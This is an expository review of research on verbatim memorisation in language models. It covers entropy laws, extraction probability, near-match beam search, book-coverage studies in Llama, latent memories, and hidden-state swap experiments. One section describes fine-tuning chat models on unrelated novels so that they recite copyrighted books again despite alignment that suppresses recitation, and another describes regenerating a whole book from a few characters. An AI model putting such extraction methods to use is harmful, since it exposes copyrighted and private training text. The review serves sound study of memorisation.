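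Small differences like this become more useful when combined across many texts. Potts and colleagues can detect whether one model derives from another by correlating the order of the first model's training examples with the probabilities the second assigns to them. A derived model tends to assign higher probabilities to examples the first model saw later in training, though the effect on any one text is too small to prove anything.

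### Is varied text harder to memorise?

Text entropy would be a convenient guide to memorisation because a developer could calculate it before training. In *Entropy-Memorization Law*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy tracks memorisation in 240,000 passages from the training data of OLMo-1B, a small open model. They gave the model 100 tokens of each passage and compared its next 50 with the original by edit distance, which is the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, so 0 is a perfect match.

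For single passages, text entropy correlated only weakly with edit distance, at 0.58. A passage of 50 tokens contains at most 50 different tokens out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, so its measured entropy is a noisy estimate. Huang and colleagues therefore pooled all the passages with the same edit distance and calculated each pool's entropy. The correlation rose to 0.972, and it was 0.945 for OLMo 2 7B. The version published in April 2026, *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, renames the law a "linearity" and reports it for more models, including Pythia-70M (correlation 0.92).

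The high figures were calculated from group averages, which remove most of the scatter between individual passages. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot predict how well a model will reproduce any single passage. Some of the trend may also come from the size of the pools. Close matches are rare, so their pools are much smaller and have room for fewer different tokens. The perfectly reproduced passages contained only about a fiftieth of the vocabulary.

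A bigger problem is that the same straight line appeared for text the model had not trained on. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 2 7B with recent questions from the LiveBench benchmark and found a correlation of 0.965. In one close match, the prompt contained a table of zeros and the model continued it with more zeros. They propose using the height of the line to detect whether a collection of text was in the training data, and this gave the right answer in eight of the ten cases they list. In both errors, the unseen text had the same sources as the training text. For Pythia-6.9B on Wikipedia passages, the line started at nearly the same height for training text (2.89 bits) and unseen text (3.01 bits).

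The most likely explanation is that models predict repetitive text better than varied text, whether or not they have memorised it. This would also resolve an apparent conflict with Speicher and colleagues, whose models memorised the most varied strings fastest. Those models still predicted the less varied strings better while they were guessing. Most passages in OLMo's deduplicated training data probably occur too rarely for a model to do more than make informed guesses.

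*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found a related pattern in Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen3. The training examples that were easiest to memorise formed a distinct cluster; they compressed to a small size and had low perplexity. Models therefore most readily memorise repetitive, predictable text, which is also the text they can most easily continue without having memorised it. Neither loss nor text entropy can distinguish memorisation from ordinary prediction without some comparison.

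### How low is low enough?

A single cut-off for loss or probability won't work for every kind of text. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), the same cut-off classified none of the training strings as memorised in a high-entropy language and nearly all of them in a low-entropy one.

The right cut-off also depends on the length of the passage. In their comparison of training passages with unseen ones, Cooper and colleagues set it at a probability that almost none of the unseen passages exceeded. For OLMo 2 32B and continuations of 10 tokens, the cut-off was 0.95, which allows an average loss of only about 0.005 nats per token. For 50 tokens it was about 0.000009, or 0.23 nats per token. A continuation with an average loss of 0.1 nats would therefore count as memorised at 50 tokens but not at 10. (Extraction probabilities, which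 the next section covers, work on the same scale.)

An advantage of this method is that the cut-off also rises when something other than training on the text makes it easier to produce. In an extreme test, Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of the same model to repeat passages word for word. It repeated 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the unseen ones, so its success was no evidence of memorisation. However, the method requires unseen text of the same kind, and some material has none, such as Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories.

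### Correcting for common text

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, offer a comparison that requires only the finished model and a sample of its training text. Their example is a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". Even if that exact sentence is in the training data, the model may produce the name because it is a common placeholder. Bayes' rule separates the two explanations:

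P(suffix given prefix) = P(suffix) × P(prefix given suffix) / P(prefix)

The left-hand side can be high because the suffix is common everywhere, or because it has a special connection with this prefix. Tiwari and colleagues count only the second case as memorisation. They require that P(suffix given prefix) exceed a threshold *m*, so that there is some real chance of a leak, and that the ratio

P(suffix given prefix) / P(suffix)

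exceed a second threshold *n*. To estimate P(suffix), they give the model 5,000 random prefixes from the training data, calculate the probability of the suffix after each, and take the average. "John Doe" would have a fairly high average, which lowers its ratio. They set *n* separately for each model, using the average ratio for suffixes that are known to be easy to predict.

They applied this to two families of open models, OPT and the original Llama. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first threshold failed the second. The highest figures were for suffixes that were four-token names, many of them names of well-known people and places. Of 1,000 sequences that each occur only once in the Pile, about 40% failed. The share that passed both thresholds generally fell as models got larger, which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign that larger models reproduce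 more text by generalising.

These percentages do not mean that most of what the standard test finds is spurious, because greedy decoding would not have extracted many of the sequences that passed the first threshold. That threshold was deliberately low, at 1% for four-token names and 0.01% for 50-token continuations.

Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against retraining, which is a more direct method. For each of 50 sentences from a Wikipedia collection, they trained a small GPT-2 model with that sentence left out. The ratio correlated at 0.71 with the resulting drop in probability. They describe it as a way of ranking passages rather than a calibrated substitute for retraining, and their printed scores support that caution. "Leon Jaworski" after "special prosecutor" scored 3.0, which taken literally would mean the name is a third as likely after a random passage as after those words.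 That is hard to believe. The order at least looks sensible, with the top scores going to obscure strings such as "Gore's Warmista-Fest".

The ratio has two weaknesses for studying storage. Repeating a passage raises P(suffix) as well as P(suffix given prefix), so the ratio can understate memorisation of heavily repeated text, such as software licences. The ratio also doesn't correct for text that follows a rule, although it corrects for common text. If the prefix counts from 181 to 191, "192, 193, 194" is almost certain to come next, but it is very unlikely after a random passage. The ratio would therefore be very large even if the model had never seen that list.

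A simpler approach is to apply a series of filters. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) starts with all the model output that matches training text and keeps only matches of at least 50 tokens, to remove chance matches. It then keeps only natural language, to remove code and boilerplate, and finally only spans whose first 50 tokens occur fewer than ten times in the training data, to remove duplicated text. The natural-language filter can matter a great deal, since 82% of what the open model OLMo 3 produced without a prompt looked like code. However, the filters also discard some passages that the model has memorised, such as the MIT licence.

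### When the token window changes the verdict

An average loss can hide a single token that greedy decoding would get wrong. Suppose a model gives 49 tokens of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.98 each and the remaining one 0.02, with a different token most likely at that position. The average loss is 0.098 nats, but greedy decoding gets that token wrong. If the model gives all 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the average loss is slightly higher, at 0.105 nats, yet greedy decoding reproduces the whole passage.

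In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images, on canaries that each contained a code of 16 random characters. They then trained it further on unrelated material and checked whether its memory of the codes had changed. Their main measure was the average loss over the first 20 tokens of the reply. In the text canaries, the first ten of those tokens were an introduction that contained none of the code, and the measure left out the last four of the code's 13 tokens.

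| Canaries and further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, whole code | Codes reproduced by greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text canaries, then screenshot tasks | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 88% (100% before) |
| Text canaries, then refusals of harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% (no change) |
| Partly learned image canaries, then screenshot tasks | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% (no change) |

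In the first row, the 20-token average missed real damage. Nearly all of it was at the last token of the code, where the loss rose from about 0.0001 to 0.12 nats. The failures involved only 3 of the 20 canaries, and in 58 of 60 trials the model still produced the code within 16 attempts. In the second row, the 20-token average wrongly suggests that the model was forgetting the canaries. About 99% of the change was in the introduction, and the codes were intact.

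The third case is ambiguous. The loss fell over the early part of the code but rose over the whole code, so the later part must have become less predictable. The model never produced a complete code. It may have remembered the early part better, or it may only have become more familiar with the format. Fan and colleagues recommend testing decoys, codes of the same form that the model never trained on. If the loss falls on the decoys too, the change has nothing to do with the secret. Exposure relies on the same kind of comparison.

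Fan and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results of 34 training conditions in a single model, and the changes in loss are tiny. The examples show that the choice of window can reverse the conclusion, but give little idea of how often this happens. Fan and colleagues recommend reporting the loss over the whole secret, the loss on each part of the text, and whether the model can produce the secret.

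### Completing passages removed from training

The most direct control is to delete a passage from the training data, train the model again and see whether it can still complete the passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with between 350 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents.

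Liu and colleagues deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and trained new models from scratch. The models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. When the researchers instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a listed sequence, the figure fell to about 1%.

Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the surviving sequences and searched the original training data for similar text. They found near-duplicates of every sequence in the sample, which differed from the deleted text just enough to escape the filter. As the filters became stricter, the surviving sequences shifted from things like famous quotations to patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case where a model had composed a distinctive passage without either close copies or a pattern to follow.

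They also showed that models can memorise a text from badly damaged copies. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, such as part of a news article, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In one experiment, they replaced about half of the tokens in each version with random ones, in different places each time. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to complete the original text verbatim. The models did much less well when the researchers cut the text into short pieces and surrounded them with random tokens, and they mostly failed when the pieces were 25 tokens long.

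Cooper and colleagues object to using such results as evidence that extraction is an unreliable sign of memorisation. They argue that a passage with near-duplicates in the training data was never really absent from it. Liu and colleagues accept much of this, and say that many of the surviving sequences count as members of the training set under a different definition. The two groups disagree mainly about what counts as having trained on a passage, rather than about what the models did.

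In experiments on storage, the definition affects which control model to use. A researcher who deleted only exact copies could conclude that a model predicts 40% of these passages through general language ability, when it had learned most of them from slightly different copies.

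## How much memorised text does exact matching miss?

Researchers use control models and unseen text to avoid overcounting memorised text. The standard test also misses some memorised text, because the model gets one attempt and only a perfect copy counts.

Suppose a model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99. Sampling will then reproduce the whole passage with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If each token has a probability of 0.9, this falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so a single sample would almost always fail to match, even though the model still predicts the passage far better than it predicts unfamiliar prose. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would reproduce the passage in both cases, but it fails if a wrong token is even slightly more probable than the correct one at any position.

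Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, discuss the sentence in *The Great Gatsby* that calls Tom and Daisy "careless people". Llama 1 13B, an open model that Meta trained on the book, continued the sentence by greedy decoding with the right words but ended with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. The model assigned that version a probability of 14.8% and the exact text 14.3%. Because the standard test requires the greedy output to match exactly, it counts the sentence as not memorised.

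### From one attempt to a probability

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed measuring how likely a model is to produce a training passage instead of checking a single output. A program can calculate this without having the model generate any text. It runs the whole passage through the model once, reads off the probability of the correct token at each position in the continuation, and multiplies these probabilities together.

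Experiments usually assume top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40, which means the program considers only the 40 most likely tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If the correct token falls outside the top 40 even once, the exact passage has a probability of zero.

The result, *p*, determines how many attempts someone would need to extract the passage. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so reaching 95% takes four attempts when *p* is 0.61 and nearly 600 when it is 0.005. Greedy decoding, by contrast, does not distinguish a passage that a model would produce half the time from one that it would produce once in 500 attempts.

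### Counting near matches

This measure still requires the exact text, so in the *Gatsby* example it leaves out the version with the ellipsis, which any reader would call a copy. A fuller measure adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a few edits of the original, but there are too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens out of 50. Estimating the total by sampling can take about 100,000 samples for each passage.

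*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) offers a cheaper method, which follows only the most promising continuations:

1. Give the model the 50-token opening and keep the 20 likeliest next tokens.
2. Extend each of these 20 partial continuations with its own 40 likeliest next tokens, which makes 800 candidates, and calculate the probability of each candidate so far.
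3. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the candidates are 50 tokens long, but keep all 800 at the last step.
5. Add up the probabilities of the candidates that are within five token edits of the true text.

The total is a lower bound, because each probability in it is exact and the search's only possible error is to miss some near matches. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. It works because a probable continuation can rarely depart from the model's first choices. Any token that isn't the first choice has a probability of at most 0.5, so a continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 can contain at most nine such tokens (0.5¹⁰ is below 0.001). A refined version also drops candidates as soon as they differ too much from the true text, so it can keep more of the others.

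For the sentence about Tom and Daisy, the search found a total probability of 71.6%, about five times that of the exact text. Cooper and colleagues then compared four criteria on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The table shows the share of passages that met each criterion.

| Criterion | Exact text | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding produces it | 0.61% | 1.62% |
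| Its probability is at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test found about a quarter of the passages that met the loosest criterion. The gap was wider for larger models. The rates stayed close to zero under every criterion on Wikipedia text written after training ended, so the passages that met only the looser criteria were not simply easy to predict.

The model's version often differed only trivially from the original. In Llama 2 70B, 1,606 overlapping sequences from *The Great Gatsby* reached the 0.1% threshold only when near matches counted. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero. In one case, the model put a space after a dash where the file had none, and the near matches had a combined probability of 78%.

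Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel. If so, it could have memorised one edition exactly and appear to remember another imperfectly. Near matches therefore show that exact matching misses memorised text, but the memory behind a near match may still be exact.

### Two hundred books

Average rates like these also hide large differences between texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. This pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books was included in the training data for both Llama and Pythia. They chose 100 of the books at random. The other 100 included popular titles, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

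Each test used the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage as a prompt and measured the probability that the model would produce the other 50. A new test started every ten characters through each book, which meant about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage was the share of its characters that fell within at least one continuation above a chosen probability, usually 0.1%.

In Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of random sequences from Books3 passed the 0.1% threshold, and most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%. But the model had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of the first Harry Potter book. The table uses three stricter thresholds to compare Harry Potter with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

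| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia-12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia-12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

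Size explains only part of the variation. Coverage of *The Alchemist* at the 0.1% threshold was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, but 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek 67B, which are about as large. Newer versions of Llama tended to memorise more than older ones of similar size. The most memorised books were often popular. *Hubble* found that popularity made little difference when the number of copies was the same, so popular books are probably memorised more because they, and quotations from them, occur more often in training data.

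As a control, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It could reproduce only well-known quotations, including some from the King James Bible. As a second control, they tested Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published in 2025, after the model's training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no continuation had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, even with prompts of 800 tokens. The 0.1% threshold is therefore very cautious.

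High coverage does not mean the whole book can be extracted from the model, because every test supplies another 50 tokens of the real text. To test whether the model could generate the book without those passages, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the first line of Harry Potter. The model generated 50 tokens at a time by beam search, with up to 3,000 tokens of its own output as the prompt. When it would have ended the text, the program inserted the next chapter heading. The result was almost identical to the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

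Nearly all of that text must have come from the weights, and each part evidently cued the next. The researchers call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested. The result also doesn't show whether the weights contain one long record or many local associations that happen to connect.

Coverage can be low even when the model has stored a passage. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Longer prompts had no such effect on the unseen novel, so they must have helped the model retrieve text it had stored from *Beloved*.

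### Memorised but out of reach

Unseen prose scores so far below 0.1% that a much lower threshold can still separate it from memorised text. In their July 2026 work on calibrated thresholds, Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of four books. For each one, they chose a later book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training ended. They removed quotations from older works, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a prequel to *The Hunger Games*. They then ran the same procedure on the remaining text and used the highest probability they found as the threshold.

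For *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was 10⁻²¹. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the book. The figure was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Coates's essays. Only one sequence passed for Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*.

Most of the text counted as memorised here can be detected from the model's probabilities but would never appear in its output. A continuation with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce, which at a thousand attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within a more realistic 100,000 attempts, the model would produce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if five edits are allowed.

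It is debatable whether all of this text is "stored" in the ordinary sense. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage corresponds to a typical probability of 38% for each token. The model predicts a passage just above this threshold better than it predicts comparable prose, but greedy decoding could easily get many of the passage's words wrong. The threshold also depends on a single comparison book, so it has no estimated error rate, unlike the threshold for Wikipedia passages.

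### Passages that disappear and return

A model may fail to recite a passage at one training checkpoint and recite it at a later one. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, tracked such passages in Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, another openly documented model. They selected text that was hard to compress and occurred only once in the deduplicated training data. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 32 tokens and counted the edits needed to turn its greedy continuation into the next 64 tokens of the original.

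The counts rose and fell between checkpoints with no trend, and passages reappeared about as often as they disappeared. For some passages, Pythia-1B's output was more than 50 edits from the original at training step 10,000 but came within 10 edits during the next 10,000 steps.

Duan and colleagues suspected that these passages had been in the weights all along. To test this, they made 200 copies of the step-10,000 checkpoint, added a little random noise to every weight in each copy, and kept the best continuation that any copy produced. This recovered passages that returned later in training, but not passages that never returned or that the model had not yet been trained on. Picking the best of 200 tries therefore can't explain the result. The passages that later returned also had much lower loss than the other two groups, so measuring loss can identify them without added noise.

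Random noise contains no information about a passage, so the model must already have stored what the noise brought back. The noise may simply have tipped the balance between two tokens. If a wrong token is slightly ahead near the start, greedy decoding can go off course and get nearly everything after it wrong, and a tiny change in the weights can put the right token back in front. (The listed Pythia sequences that failed on re-testing may be near-ties of the same kind.)

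Duan and colleagues also sampled 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the token choices are) and could not reliably recover the passages. This is only weak evidence against the near-tie explanation, because even if every correct token had a probability of 0.9, sampling would produce all 64 tokens only about once in 850 attempts.

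The claim that the model was trained on these passages only once is also less certain than it sounds. The researchers repeated the analysis without passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but this filter would miss looser copies. One of their two printed examples appears to be an automated reply from an Ubuntu help channel, and the other is a blog's disclaimer. Both kinds of text tend to recur with small changes, so training on similar text may have helped the model reproduce some of the passages.

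### Recall revived by fine-tuning

Developers usually train a chatbot further so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests, and this can suppress recitation without erasing the memorised text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, compared several versions of Llama 3.1 405B on the same books. The original version reproduced as many as 2,680 words in a row, while the instruction-following version reproduced much less. The researchers then fine-tuned the instruction-following version only on novels by Haruki Murakami, training it to expand plot summaries into prose, and it again produced long stretches of books by other authors.

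Fine-tuning had a similar effect on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which then produced passages of more than 460 words from only a plot summary. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, worked about as well as training on Murakami's. Training on machine-written stories led the models to reproduce almost no long passages. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restores access to stored books when it uses text the model has already trained on. But the machine-written stories probably also differed from novels in style, which could explain some of the gap in results.

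Their headline result, that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is much less well supported. It counts every match of five or more words. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper, who led the 200-book study, objects that such matches are too short to be valid evidence. Cooper adds that the prompts may leak the book's wording and that the fine-tuning study lacks the controls needed to estimate false positives.

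Liu and colleagues discounted wording that also appeared in the prompt, and they compared the test books with unrelated ones to estimate chance matches. But their breakdown of matches supports the objection about length. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more.

The long runs are much stronger evidence of memorisation. In GPT-4o's output for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book, far more than a plot summary or lucky guesses could explain. The fine-tuning data did not include the book, so the model must have stored this text during its original training. Fine-tuning made the text easier to retrieve. Traces of a passage can similarly survive unlearning, which is training meant to remove it.

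### The text before the prompt

Retrieval can also change while the weights stay the same. For *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, published in October 2026, researchers at Groningen and Leiden took 50,000 random web passages from the Pile. They gave the opening of each passage to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, alone, after a related document, or after an unrelated one. They counted the next 32 tokens as extractable if the model gave them a combined probability above about one in nine million, equivalent to an average loss below 0.5 nats per token.

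The table compares passages extractable from the opening alone with those extractable after a related document. Each figure is the share of all these passages that are in both groups.

| Length of opening | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 71.5% | 67.7% | 72.5% |
| 64 tokens | 88.0% | 84.0% | 90.5% |
| 128 tokens | 91.2% | 91.2% | 95.2% |

The added document changed the classification of roughly three in ten passages when the openings were short, but fewer than one in ten when the openings were 128 tokens long. Nearly all of these passages were close to the threshold, and the document usually made a passage harder to extract.

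There were some striking exceptions. Given the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama 3 8B gave the next lines a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. When the opening was placed after a document that included a discussion of words for people who love silence, the probability rose to about 1 in 7,000. Another passage was business-directory boilerplate about the "factors" used to rank search results. Its probability fell from about 6% to almost nothing after a document on factor analysis, a statistical method, perhaps because the document led the model to interpret "factors" in the statistical sense.

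A longer opening probably makes extraction more stable because it identifies the passage more fully, so the surrounding text has less influence. But the researchers did not test comparable text from outside the training data, so some of the extractable passages may be predictable without having been memorised. In one of their examples, the "recalled" continuation repeats words from the opening, which the model could have copied.

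The prompt's format had an even larger effect than the added documents. When the researchers put a passage's opening in a user's message, so that the assistant's reply had to begin with the continuation, they extracted much less memorised text from all three models. A chatbot's failure to continue a passage is therefore weak evidence that the passage is not in its weights.

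## Is a memorised passage stored whole or rebuilt word by word?

Even when a prompt makes a model reproduce a passage, the output doesn't show how the weights store it. The model might have stored the whole text, which the opening words trigger it to reproduce. Or it might have stored only fragments, such as the rarer words, and predict the rest as it would any other prose.

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to tell these possibilities apart. The researchers, the Stanford group behind the liver-enzyme example, planted passages in Pythia models and then altered the models' hidden states to find out which states the recitation depended on.

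### Two versions of one model

Each main experiment trains two models from the same saved Pythia checkpoint. The control model trains on a stretch of Pythia's original data. The treatment model trains on the same text in the same order, except that a planted passage replaces a training example at regular intervals, such as once every 10,000 examples.

The training algorithm, or optimiser, keeps a running average of recent updates. Starting it from scratch would give the first few batches too much influence, so in most of the experiments Huang and colleagues first ran it on a million examples.

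The dataset contains 100 passages of 256 tokens each, taken from Wikipedia articles, BBC news, scientific papers, quotations from novels, and code in three new programming languages, all published after the Pile. No passage shares more than 50 characters with the Pile. Each passage also has a shuffled version with the same tokens in random order, which keeps the vocabulary but removes the grammar and meaning.

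To measure memorisation, the researchers prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from a passage and let it generate 64 tokens by greedy decoding. The memorised length is the longest correct continuation that any of these prompts produced, counted from the first generated token. They left out prompts that already contained the first eight tokens of the continuation, since the model could have copied those tokens from the prompt.

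### One exposure is rarely enough

Before planting any sequences, Huang and colleagues examined what Pythia-6.9B had memorised in its original training. Of the memorised sequences they sampled, 94% occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, or at least about 20 times in the full set of 98 million, even though the data set's developers had removed near-duplicates. The researchers read the other 6% and found four types of sequence, none of which required the model to memorise from a single exposure.

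| Type | Share of the rare sequences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Program code that reuses a name given in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | A psalm that also occurs with other spacing or wording |
| Induction | 17% | Rows of numbers that rise by one |
| Composition | 8% | The liver enzymes and their abbreviations |

They also tested single exposure directly by placing a passage in one batch, training the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, and checking the memorised length every ten steps. With batches of 128 examples, the larger model's memorised length peaked at about 12 tokens, averaged over 16 passages, compared with about 5 tokens for shuffled passages.

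The set-up favoured memorisation. The learning rate was about twice Pythia's at that point, the optimiser was new, and the batches were smaller than Pythia's original 1,024 examples, so a single passage was diluted much less. Huang and colleagues conclude that models up to this size are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

Later work mostly agrees. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier trained classifiers on Pythia's attention patterns and found no distinct pattern for sequences memorised from a few copies. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared fine-tuning sequences that were about equally easy for the model at the start. In all but one comparison, the memorised sequences shared more eight-token phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data than the others did. The main conflicting evidence comes from Duan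 and colleagues, who found that passages shown to the model only once resurfaced later in training, though some of these may have had looser copies.

### Later checkpoints and shuffled text

A better language model might memorise less because it can rely on general rules, or it might memorise more because it has less to store when it already predicts a text well. To test this, Huang and colleagues planted the same kinds of passage in checkpoints saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps. They used 40 copies of each passage for the 160-million-parameter model and 20 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

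At both sizes, later checkpoints memorised longer stretches. The larger model also memorised more than the smaller one, despite having half as many copies. All the checkpoints of a given size trained on the same new data with the same learning rate, so neither explains why later checkpoints memorised more. Huang and colleagues attribute this to better language ability. Another possible reason is that a model at step 1,000 is still changing quickly as it learns the basics, which may overwrite the planted passages.

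The three checkpoints fall at roughly 1%, 7% and 56% of Pythia's training, so they can't show whether the ability to memorise rises steadily. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, which would put the peak between the second and third checkpoints. Eichin and colleagues found that much of Pythia-1B's memorisation happened early in training, but they tracked text from the original data and did not compare how well different checkpoints memorise new text.

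Shuffled passages were harder to memorise than the originals, except in the 2.8-billion-parameter model at step 10,000. This counts against the idea that a model mainly recalls a passage through a unique cue, because shuffled text is full of rare token combinations that could serve as cues. The gap between shuffled and original passages was smaller when they appeared once every 10,000 examples instead of once every 50,000.

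The result need not conflict with the random-letter experiments either, in which the least predictable strings were the quickest to memorise, because Speicher and colleagues compared random strings only with each other. In the Stanford experiments, too, perplexity fell faster on the shuffled passages that the models memorised than on the originals. But perplexity starts much higher on shuffled text, so it has further to fall before greedy decoding gets every token right.

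Later checkpoints were also better at memorising shuffled text, even though grammar doesn't help there. Huang and colleagues suggest that, by training on material such as web addresses and the digits of pi, models learn a general way to store arbitrary strings.

### Swapping hidden states

These results suggest that language ability helps a model to memorise, but not how the model uses it when reciting. For that, Huang and colleagues altered the model's hidden states during recitation. They call a prompt that leads the model to recite a passage a trigger. If the trigger's hidden states contained the whole passage, every recited token should depend on them. The test works as follows:

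1. Give the treatment model the trigger and the part of the passage it has recited so far, and note which token it predicts next.
2. Run the same model on a random text from the Pile and record its hidden states.
3. Repeat the first run, but at one token of the trigger and one layer, replace the hidden state with the one recorded at the same position and layer.
4. See whether the prediction changes, then repeat with other random texts, trigger tokens and layers.

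If replacing a state changes the prediction, the model was using that state. For each recited token, the researchers look for the place in the trigger where swaps do the most damage. The token's dependency score is 1 minus the share of swaps at that place after which the model still predicts the right token. A score of 1 means that the prediction never survives a swap there, and 0 means that no single state in the trigger matters. (The printed formula takes the largest surviving share, but the accompanying explanation only makes sense with the smallest.)

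The Stanford AI Lab's example is the first sentence of Harry Potter, in which the Dursleys are proud to be "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The model's prediction of "thank" depends on the hidden state at the name "Dursley" around layer 9, while its prediction of "much" depends only on "thank" and "very", which it has just generated. Anyone who speaks English could supply "much" there without having read the book.

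Tests on 50 planted sequences in the 160-million-parameter model gave similar results. As the recitation went on, fewer tokens depended on the trigger. Those that didn't often depended on nearby grammar, such as an object predicted from its verb or a closing bracket from the opening one. In sequences without clear structure, the recited tokens depended on more of the trigger, especially its rarer tokens. The pattern also held for 50 sequences that Pythia-6.9B had memorised in its original training.

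Huang and colleagues conclude that no hidden state in the trigger encodes the entire passage, and that the model may memorise only some of the tokens and fill in the others. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) supports the second point with a different method, comparing models with reference models that had less exposure to the same text. Across twelve settings, a tenth of the token positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total gain in log-probability, counting only positions where there was a gain.

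The swaps may overstate how many tokens are independent of the trigger. Each swap replaces one state and leaves the rest of the prompt alone, so if two words each identify the passage, replacing only one of them will make no difference. A passage that is absent from the hidden states could also still be stored whole in the weights. The model might retrieve it one token at a time, using the last few tokens as a cue to look up the next one in dedicated weights, much as Pythia-1B did with random letters.

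### What counts as a trigger?

For most of the recited tokens that depended on the trigger, the model used hidden states from the middle layers, where it has already combined each word with its context. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that triggers carry high-level features, such as "characters in Harry Potter", more than exact words. If so, a reworded prompt with similar features should also lead the model to recite the passage.

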